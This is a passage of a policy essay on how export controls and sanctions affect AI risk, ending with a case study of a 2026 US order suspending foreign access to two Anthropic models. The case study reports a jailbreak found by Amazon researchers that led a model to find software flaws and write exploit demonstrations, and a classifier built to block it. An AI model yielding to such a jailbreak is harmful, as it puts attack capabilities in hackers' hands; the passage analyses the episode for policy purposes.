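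American policy has used little of this leverage. When the government opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, it asked exporters to protect American supply, verify the chips and keep out unauthorised users. Those conditions address who gets the compute, but none requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities. The Diffusion Framework came closer because it offered chips in return for safety and security measures, but it never took effect in practice.

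The Chip Security Act would provide some of the mechanisms that Belfield wants. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes a version that passed a House committee in March. That version would let the Commerce Department choose among several options, such as checking a chip's location or "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can bring the chips back or hide other evidence. The Semiconductor Industry Association complains instead that the mechanisms are untested and may not be feasible.

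### Who gains commercially

Some AI companies that support chip controls on safety grounds would also profit from them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly for strict controls in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Two months later, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri quotes this phrase as an example of companies using the race with China to resist regulation.

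Export controls help American AI companies by holding back Chinese competitors, some of which give their models away. They can also leave more chips for American buyers. The Institute for Progress argues that while supply is tight, the United States loses more compute than China gains from each H200 exported, because the same factory capacity could have made a newer, faster chip. The argument is about national advantage, but the American companies waiting for the newer chips would benefit first. The January rule also protects these companies by requiring that exports cause no delay to American customers.

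A control that slowed Chinese AI would help American developers commercially whether or not it made the world safer. This is a good reason to distrust a developer's own estimate of how much safety the controls provide, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Opponents of the controls can have commercial interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell the H200 chip to China and has argued that such sales would benefit the United States.

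A more useful test is whether a company also supports measures that burden it. A cloud company that backs chip controls could agree to identify its own Chinese customers and report how much compute they rent. ChinaTalk says none of the four largest American providers would give it this information. A developer could commit to using part of any lead for safety work, and let outsiders check. The government could also make such a commitment a condition of protection, but the chip rules of the past four years impose duties on exporters, data centres and buyers abroad. An American developer that gains six months from these rules is free to use the time to build a more powerful model.

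## How export controls and sanctions can create AI risk

Some governments count export controls as a source of AI risk. China does so officially in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from TC260, the national committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. The framework separates "inherent safety risks", which come from the technology, from risks in how people use it. The inherent risks include opaque algorithms, biased training data and hidden backdoors. Under supply-chain security, they also include the risk that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", which could cut off chips, software and tools.

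Elsewhere in the same document, TC260 tells Chinese developers to obey export control rules when they supply models and algorithms abroad. The two passages can be consistent, since a government can object to broad trade restrictions and still require licences for sensitive exports. TC260 also wants developers to trace how customers use AI to prevent its use in making weapons of mass destruction, which has long been a purpose of export controls. But TC260 gives no test for telling a legitimate control from a coercive one, except that it calls the foreign measures unilateral, and that term applies to a Chinese licence rule for models as much as to an American one for chips.

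### A safety risk, an economic risk or a complaint

Calling an export restriction an inherent risk of AI is odd, because the risk depends on government policy rather than on the technology. For example, identical chips in Shanghai and Singapore carry different supply risks because of a US government decision.

The label has a practical effect, though, because TC260 pairs its risks with countermeasures for developers. For this risk, it recommends that developers consider the security of their supply of chips, software, tools and data, and repair flaws quickly. A Chinese developer can respond to American policy by changing suppliers, so choosing a Huawei chip over a faster Nvidia one can count as a safety precaution. Huawei would profit from that choice and contributed to the second version of the framework, but the passage on export restrictions was already in the first.

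An interrupted supply can make AI less safe, depending on what stops arriving. Suppose a hospital group runs a diagnostic system on 100 imported processors and needs 90 of them at busy times. If 4% fail each year and the group can't buy replacements, it will have 92 left after two years and 88 after three. From then on, some scans will be late on busy days, and a patient could die as a result. Losing software updates could be worse, since attackers could exploit a flaw that hospitals in other countries had already fixed.

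If an export control stops a developer from buying 10,000 processors to train its next model, the developer loses time and sales, but no existing system becomes less safe. The delay may even help if the new model would have been dangerous. American chip rules mainly concern large quantities of advanced chips, so most of the harm they do to Chinese companies is probably economic. Some Chinese scholars also describe the harm as economic. *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理* (Yang, Zhang and Li, 2024), an article on AI and global industrial chains, lists the results of great-power rivalry as shortages, dependence on foreign technology, closed markets and an unequal division of the gains.

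TC260 wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. That initiative already opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains, so the passage largely restates Chinese foreign policy.

But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a study of the framework's second version for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concludes that the framework's main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Officials launched that version at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting for the UN General Assembly the following week. Neither version is binding, but the first has already led to standards for labelling AI-generated content. The passage on export restrictions is therefore best read as expressing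 a mainly economic concern in diplomatic language, along with a narrower safety concern about keeping existing systems running.

### The second version, with wider risks and five grades

China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It adds a third category, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of large-scale AI use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, these include job replacement, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation. China Daily quotes a warning of "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". The first version mentioned employment only vaguely, as one of several traditional views that AI might change.

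In this respect, China's framework now resembles the broad frame. Sheehan and Singer find that version 2.0 also covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control more extensively than its predecessor, so the wider scope has not displaced catastrophic risks. They are less sure which of its nearly 30 risks matter most to the Chinese Communist Party. Control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far.

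Version 2.0 also introduces five risk grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the AI is, and where and how widely people use it. A regulator might therefore give a diagnostic tool a higher grade than a music recommender built on the same model. This method doesn't suit an export ban, because a ban has no level of intelligence to assess and could affect both the diagnostic tool and the music recommender.

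Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that version 2.0 still includes supply-chain security among its governance measures. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer discuss whether the revision kept the accusation about foreign export restrictions. The accusation would fit poorly in the new category, which covers AI's effects on society, because an export ban is a government action that affects the AI industry.

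### What sanctioned states claim

Other governments under sanctions have made a related claim in international forums. In September 2023 the G77, a large group of developing countries at the UN, met in Cuba, which has been under an American embargo for six decades. The group's declaration said that unilateral sanctions severely impede science, technology and innovation. The BRICS group, whose members include Russia and Iran as well as China, condemned unilateral coercive measures at its 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, saying they harm development, health and food security.

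These declarations are about fairness and development. They say that sanctions deprive people of the benefits of technology, which can be true even if sanctions make no AI system more dangerous. TC260 goes further by listing export restrictions as a safety risk. Supporting that claim requires showing that a control makes harm more likely by changing how people behave or the condition of the systems they use.

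Export controls and sanctions could create AI risk by provoking retaliation, reducing contact between researchers, affecting how developers test and release models, or contributing to a war over Taiwan. The evidence is best for retaliation and gets weaker in the order listed.

### Retaliation through raw materials

On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in weapons, fibre optics and some chips.

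The next exchange of restrictions involved AI more directly. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List, which already had 3,163 entries, to any subsidiary in which a listed company holds at least half the shares. In October China, which refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, announced wide controls on these metals, which are used in strong magnets and chipmaking equipment. Chinese officials were to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year.

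Retaliation can therefore push a government to drop its own export controls. If the American rule on subsidiaries made the world safer, China's hold on rare earths helped to remove that protection. A government that expects to trade away a control after two months gains little safety from it and may still provoke hostility.

It is harder to show that retaliation makes AI itself more dangerous. A shortage of rare earths would delay new chipmaking machines and then new chips, which would slow AI development in many countries at once. Hospitals outside China might wait for spare parts, and prices might rise for everyone. Lu and Cai cite a 2022 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that producing chips locally would raise their cost by 35% to 65%. At a 50% increase, a budget for 900 chips would buy only 600. That is a serious economic loss, but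 retaliation probably affects safety by increasing hostility, which leads competitors in the race model to take fewer precautions, and nobody has measured that effect.

The best reply is that China could use its minerals in this way even if the United States had no chip controls. In April 2025, China required export licences for seven rare earths in response to American tariffs. Lifting the chip controls would remove only one of China's reasons to retaliate. Countries that depend on Chinese materials can also open mines and refineries outside China, although that takes years.

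### Less contact and less sight of a rival

Lu and Cai, who work at Tongji University in Shanghai, blame American "decoupling" for a decline in joint research. They say nearly 40% of American AI research in 2023 involved partners in other countries, and that the share has been falling sharply. Researchers in Western countries increasingly publish with one another, they say, while Chinese researchers increasingly publish with those in developing countries. They argue that this weakens research on ethics and risk prevention, since scientists from different countries no longer study the same problems together.

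Lu and Cai's figures don't establish that export controls are responsible. The source they cite is an American government publication from 2024, so it can't show the effects of the second Trump administration, the period their article is about. Visa rules and security checks on research funding probably affect joint research more than chip controls do. Lu and Cai report that about 70% of AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, which gives visa officials a lot of influence over who works with whom.

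A trade rule did disrupt scientific contact in one case. In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and the IEEE, a professional body that publishes many engineering journals, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. The IEEE had acted out of caution, and it reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that the rule allowed them to review papers. A clear exemption for safety research could prevent much of this unnecessary caution without allowing more chip exports to China.

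Export controls can also hide a rival's resources. Nvidia knows how many chips it sells legally, but outsiders have to guess how many smugglers move through front companies. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China is more than five times the bottom. This is better evidence of lost visibility than the figures on joint research, because the ban directly causes the secrecy. Without the ban, the United States would know more about China's chips, but China would have more of them. Few governments would strengthen an opponent to get that information, even though it is useful.

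Lu and Cai also worry about military AI. Each side keeps its systems secret, so the other assumes the worst and may mistake a defensive system for preparation to attack. When Lu and Cai wrote, the two countries had no basic rules on which uses of deepfakes, automated attacks or autonomous weapons were unacceptable, or on how to establish that an incident was an accident. These are good reasons for the two governments to talk, but they are weak evidence against chip controls, because armed forces keep their weapons secret with or without them.

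Qi's (2025) theory in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism") suggests how lost contact could make things worse. Qi, a political scientist at Peking University, sorts AI risks by severity and by how easily people can identify them. States tend to cooperate on severe risks that are easy to identify, even if they distrust each other. When a severe risk is hard to identify, as with AI in military command, they tend to compete and tighten their restrictions on technology.

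If Qi is right, restrictions could lead to more restrictions. Suppose an American laboratory and a Chinese one test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, and a new rule ends the exchange. Each government then knows less about the other's models, so it has more trouble identifying the risks and sees more reason to add another rule. This loop is inferred from the theory, and its size is unknown.

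The controls have not so far prevented the United States and China from holding talks on AI, though the talks might have achieved more without them. In October 2023 the United States tightened its chip rules, and in November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to begin government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, according to Qi, the two presidents reached common ground on AI risks, including the use of AI with nuclear weapons.

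### How restricted developers release and test their models

Chip controls may give Chinese developers a reason to publish their models. Lu and Cai describe open release as a way around American restrictions, because programmers anywhere can improve a published model and people can download it without anyone shipping hardware. They report that users on Hugging Face have built more than 10,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

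Open release spreads useful technology, but a developer that has published a model can't recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Version 2.0 of China's framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks. The framework's proposed remedy is stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next, which they find unsatisfying.

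A control could therefore increase the risk of misuse. Suppose it delays a Chinese model by six months but also persuades the developer to publish the model instead of running it on its own servers. A criminal gang would have to wait six months longer, but would then have a model that nobody could monitor or switch off.

Companies also release models openly for ordinary commercial reasons. Meta released its Llama models this way even though no export control limited its supply of chips, and a developer with a slightly weaker model may give it away to attract users. Chinese developers might have done the same without the controls. The controls probably strengthened the case for open release, but Lu and Cai offer an argument about strategy, and a company's records of its decision would be better evidence.

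A shortage of chips could also reduce safety testing. Suppose a developer uses 9,000 chips for training and serving customers and 1,000 for safety work. If it loses 1,500 chips and its managers take 500 of them from safety work, safety work loses half its chips and the other uses lose 11% of theirs. Managers under commercial pressure might well make that choice, but nobody seems to have documented a case at a Chinese developer.

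Sheehan and Singer find that China's system for evaluating frontier AI lags behind the American one, but they don't attribute the lag to chip controls. They note that the science of measuring AI risks is immature everywhere, and that Beijing currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its dangers. Either fact could explain the lag without a shortage of chips. Much of what a safety team needs is also free to download, and American export rules generally exempt published research and software.

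Some tools are private, such as the questions a developer uses to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. An American company would probably refuse to share those questions with a Chinese competitor even if the law allowed it. The questions could reveal which steps in making a weapon matter most, and a developer that had seen them could train its model to pass the test.

Export controls could make AI inspections less informative by pushing Chinese developers towards Chinese hardware. Belfield's proposed inspections would eventually rely on security features built into chips. If only American chips had these features, inspectors would miss the Chinese chips that, by ChinaTalk's estimate, already supply about a third of China's compute.

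Chinese manufacturers could add similar features, but both governments would have to trust them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. TC260 also lists both backdoors and foreign export restrictions among the inherent risks. If a chip reported its location to its manufacturer, Chinese officials could see a backdoor in what US officials consider a safeguard.

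Even so, rivals have verified agreements about weapons they built separately, as when American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's missiles. An AI agreement could combine visits to data centres with records of electricity use, and so depend less on who made the chips. Separate supply chains would make verification slower and more expensive, but far from impossible.

### Comprehensive sanctions

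Comprehensive sanctions, such as those the United States has on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, restrict nearly all dealings with a country. They can affect payments, cloud accounts and maintenance contracts, so they harm people who would never buy an advanced chip.

In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Users there lost access to private code repositories and paid services. A programmer who maintained a hospital's software could have lost the code she needed to fix a security flaw. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained a US government licence and restored full service in Iran.

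Companies may also refuse business that the law allows. Suppose a software supplier earns $20,000 a year from an Iranian clinic and would face a $1 million fine if it broke the rules. If its lawyer estimates a 3% chance of breaking them by mistake, the expected fine is $30,000, so the supplier is better off canceling the contract. The clinic then runs its diagnostic system without updates, which no official intended.

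Comprehensive sanctions are therefore more clearly linked to unsafe systems than chip controls are, because they can interrupt the maintenance of software that people already use. Chip controls mostly affect what a developer can build next. The harm from sanctions falls largely on ordinary users and probably adds little to the risk of catastrophe from frontier models, since none of the three countries has a leading AI developer.

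Supporters of sanctions can reply that security tools also help attackers. A program that finds flaws in a hospital's network is as useful to a North Korean hacker as to the hospital's own staff. That is a stronger reason to be selective about exemptions than to cut off a clinic's updates. The GitHub licence suggests that a government can permit a useful service while keeping the rest of its sanctions, although users waited a year and a half for it.

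### Taiwan and escalation

A war over Taiwan would be far worse than any of these harms. One argument that chip controls make war more likely is that they give China less reason to protect Taiwan's chip factories, because China would lose less if they were destroyed. Suppose Taiwanese chips are worth $100 billion a year to China and $300 billion to the United States and its allies. If controls already deny China $30 billion worth, destroying the factories would cost China only another $70 billion a year, while the United States and its allies would still lose $300 billion.

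A government that expects controls to make it steadily weaker may also prefer to fight early. Historians often cite Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after an American oil embargo. The comparison with China is limited because Japan's navy burned its oil reserves every day, whereas chips that China already owns will work for years, and China can make some of its own. The embargo was also a response to Japanese expansion, so it did not start the conflict by itself.

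Rendall and colleagues describe a danger that does not depend on Taiwan. They suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might be drawn to automating decisions about nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. A policy designed to keep a rival behind could put that rival in this position. Several countries have given assurances that humans will remain in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. Their argument is about an AI race in general, and they offer no data on export controls.

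There are strong objections to the claim that export controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. China's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry, and the loss of chips would be a small part of the damage from a war with the United States. An invader could not count on capturing working factories, which need foreign equipment, materials and skilled staff. Controls might even make war less likely if they slow China's military modernisation enough that its leaders doubt they would win.

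Past events are unlikely to show whether export controls make war more or less likely. If controls raised the chance of war from 1% to 1.1% a year, the chance over a decade would rise from 9.6% to 10.5%, and no historical record is long enough to reveal such a small change. If the war killed a million people, that increase would still mean about 9,000 expected deaths over the decade. If controls instead lowered the annual chance by 0.1 percentage points, they would prevent about as many deaths, and the evidence does not show which case is closer to the truth.

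## Weighing a control's benefits and harms in the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export control law to bar foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. This single order lasted 18 days, and its effects are easier to judge than those of years of chip controls, where it may be impossible to tell whether they have made a war more likely.

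The order may have kept a powerful hacking tool from attackers, but it also took the tool away from people who were using it to repair software. One way to assess a control that can have both effects is to go through six steps:

1. Name the harm that the control should reduce, and who would cause it.
2. Describe what would probably happen without the control, including what else an attacker could use.
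3. List the effects in both directions, including those on people the government wasn't trying to stop.
4. Estimate how large each effect is, when it starts and how long it lasts.
5. Compare the control with less restrictive options as well as with doing nothing.
6. Decide in advance which date or finding would end the control or force a review.

Almost any ban looks useful if nobody asks what attackers could do without the banned item. If a thief can choose among ten unlocked cars, locking one prevents little theft.

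### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like their successors, the two models shared one trained network, and Fable 5, the public version, had the stricter safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt a model past its safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it and that a 24-hour scramble followed. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release but failed.

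At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including those on its own staff. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the requirement would last until further notice. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

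The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It couldn't tell, for example, whether a user in Chicago was Canadian. Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, while its older models kept working.

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

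By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and compute for joint research.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

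The letter cited two authorities, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which applied equally to people from countries outside that set, such as Norway. The other is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

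Even if the models are controlled technology, it is unclear whether a foreigner who types a question into one has received an export. American law does recognise exports that never cross a border: a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner within the country has, legally, sent it to the place that person comes from. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might try to control in this way:

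- **The model's weights**, the numbers that make up the trained network. These are the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so such a control would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
- **Dangerous outputs.** An answer that explained how to build attack software might count as technology if export rules already covered that software. Lutnick's letter did not mention particular outputs.
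- **Any use of the running model.** This is how Anthropic understood the order, and it has the weakest legal support.

The department's earlier guidance counts against the broadest reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the department as saying that export rules do not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no product, software or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a change that would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

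The government could answer that access leaks technology through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay persuasively replies that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from them. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, while the essay calls it novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

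The law on models has not become clearer since then. In November the Commerce Department formally removed the only listed control on model weights, which was left over from the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Framework, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To stop access to another model quickly, officials would probably have to rely on a private letter again.

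### Two accounts of the danger

The government wanted to keep foreign attackers from using the models against American computer systems. An official told Axios that the technology had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

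Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much less alarming account of the technique, which it says consists essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Amazon's researchers had used it to identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

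If that is right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to another model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its comparison of models used a single report. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

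The comparison also doesn't show what a more determined attacker might have done with the technique. Fable 5 runs on the same network as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of those abilities, but Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually.

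The best argument for the order is that officials had been warned about a model already in public use, and they could reverse a shutdown in a few weeks but not an attack on a power grid. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Officials had also tried persuasion first. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a second-hand digest, officials said the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for more time and information. Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable.

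Officials are also unlikely to be satisfied with the answers developers can give. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that these answers are usually probabilistic, for example that there will probably not be many jailbreaks. An official who would be blamed for the exception has good reason to want stronger assurances.

But the argument from caution would apply to nearly every capable model, since someone can partly bypass the safeguards on any of them. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." To justify singling out Fable 5, officials needed evidence that its jailbreak gave attackers something new.

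Some observers suspect that the order was meant to punish Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Others trace the order to a South Korean telecommunications company that had received a powerful version of the model without White House permission. However, on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. That makes it less likely that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic.

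Outsiders can't settle much of this because the most important evidence isn't public. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked which tests the department had relied on and who ran them, whether other developers' models had the same ability, and what would have to change before the government restored access. More than three weeks after the order ended, Rasser wrote that the technical details of Amazon's claims were still unclear, and that it was also unclear whether any third party had validated them.

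### What the order prevented and what it cost

The order could have prevented misuse only during those 18 days, or later if defenders used the time to repair their systems. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm. Officials had said the reason for the lockdown was to strengthen the government's systems, but there is no public account of how much the government strengthened them while the models were offline.

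The new classifier is a lasting result, but its value depends on whose account is correct. If Amazon's technique was dangerous, attackers have lost it. If it produced only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, people are little safer and programmers now get more false alarms while fixing ordinary bugs. The promise of earlier government testing may be worth more, because it covers dangers unrelated to this jailbreak.

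The order also cut defenders off from Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Axios reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Some American agencies apparently lost the model too, since Reddie (2026) lists government agencies among those readmitted on 26 June. Officials had therefore removed one of the best tools for finding software flaws when they wanted flaws found and fixed. Security experts including Katie Moussouris called the order harmful to defenders, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*. Nobody seems to have measured how much defensive work stopped.

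The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If the government made such rules permanent, American developers would also find it harder to recruit from abroad.

The order probably caused customers only modest disruption. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it, and customers could return to an older model. A similar order a year after release would do far more damage. Law firms have begun to prepare clients for that possibility. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

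Investors had reason to worry for longer, because restoring access ends the loss of sales but doesn't rule out another letter. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only weeks before the order, at a valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explains that Anthropic's value and OpenAI's depend on selling their best models around the world.

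### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented, because no public figures exist for most of them. Suppose that without the order, attackers would have used a jailbroken Fable 5 in 20 serious attacks over the 18 days, each causing $50 million in damage, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that the shutdown stopped defenders from fixing flaws that then led to $80 million in damage, and that the disruption cost customers another $20 million.

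The order prevents only the damage that attackers could not have done with another model. If that damage is a share *u* of the total, the benefit is $1 billion × *u*. The cost is $100 million, so the order breaks even when *u* is 10%. The table shows the break-even share when one assumption changes.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Both costs double | 20% |
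| 10 attacks instead of 20 | 20% |
| $100 million in damage per attack | 5% |
| An added 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion attack | 7% |
| Mythos 5 stays with its partners, so defenders lose nothing | 2% |

On Anthropic's account, *u* is close to zero. If it is 1%, the order prevents $10 million in damage and costs $100 million. If Sacks is right that the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a weapon, *u* might be 50%, and the order would prevent $400 million more in damage than it costs. With only one attack, the order would cost more than the damage it prevents, even if *u* were 100%. If *u* is zero, the order prevents no damage, no matter how many attacks there are or how harmful they are. This is true even of the $500 billion attack if the attackers could have carried it out with something else.

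Testers can also estimate *u* more easily than the other numbers. They could compare how a jailbroken Fable 5 and the best models that anyone can use perform on the same hacking tasks. Anthropic ran a small version of this comparison within weeks. An independent laboratory could repeat it with more tasks and attackers who try to extend the jailbreak. The government could then publish the results without describing the jailbreak technique.

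The calculation leaves out foreign customers' loss of trust. If that loss cost another $200 million, the break-even share would rise to 30%. But perhaps not all of this should count as a cost, because a sale that an American company loses may go to a European one.

### Narrower options and a date for review

Letting its partners keep Mythos 5 looks like the easiest improvement to the order. Both Sacks and Anthropic describe a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 never had all of those safeguards. If officials distrusted a particular foreign partner, they could have required a licence for that partner by name.

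Officials could also have asked Anthropic to block more kinds of security work on Fable 5 until the new classifier was ready. People could then still have used the model to draft contracts or analyse spreadsheets. Anthropic might have refused, as officials say it refused to withdraw the model, and they had no obvious power to order the extra blocking. Rasser argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for this kind of problem. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, has emergency powers designed for the purpose, and treats all developers alike.

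The order's biggest flaw was that it sorted users by nationality. It allowed American criminals to use both models, though a jailbreak works just as well for them. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Checks on identity and purpose, like those for biologists who want wider access, would match the danger better.

R Street, an American think tank, objects more generally that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers. The objection holds for models that people have downloaded, but a developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic did so worldwide in an evening, which no chip control could do, though it was difficult to decide whose access to restore.

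The order also had no end date, and the public has never learned what conditions Anthropic had to meet. A better order might have lapsed after 14 days unless independent testers found that the jailbreak gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that could help testers judge this. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But developers would benefit from a lenient scale, so a government using it would need to do its own scoring.

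### Whom foreign users can rely on

The order showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off without notice. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this power to China's control of magnets. He expects users abroad to choose between American models they could lose at any time and alternatives that are a step behind, many of them Chinese. He thinks some countries may accept a weaker model for the sake of independence.

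India has a lot at stake in that choice. Tata Consultancy Services, one of its largest technology companies, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries and to build products on it for banks and hospitals. The June order didn't cover older Claude models, but one that covered every Claude model could interrupt the work of those employees and clients at the same time. Such a company could reduce its risk by paying to keep a second supplier ready.

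The order affected even a government that had been helping to make the model safe. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. Because the order covered foreign governments, Anthropic would have had to obtain a licence before the institute could use the models to check a fix.

China's government was considering restrictions of its own. Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* relays a Reuters report of 7 July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI in June and discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Two of Reuters' sources said officials feared that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. Alibaba had also banned its staff from using Claude because it feared surveillance.

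The American order may have encouraged these plans, but it probably didn't start them. Anthropic had unveiled the first Mythos model in April, and in May Chinese legal experts were already discussing a system that would bar developers from publishing the most powerful open models, or let them offer those models only within China.

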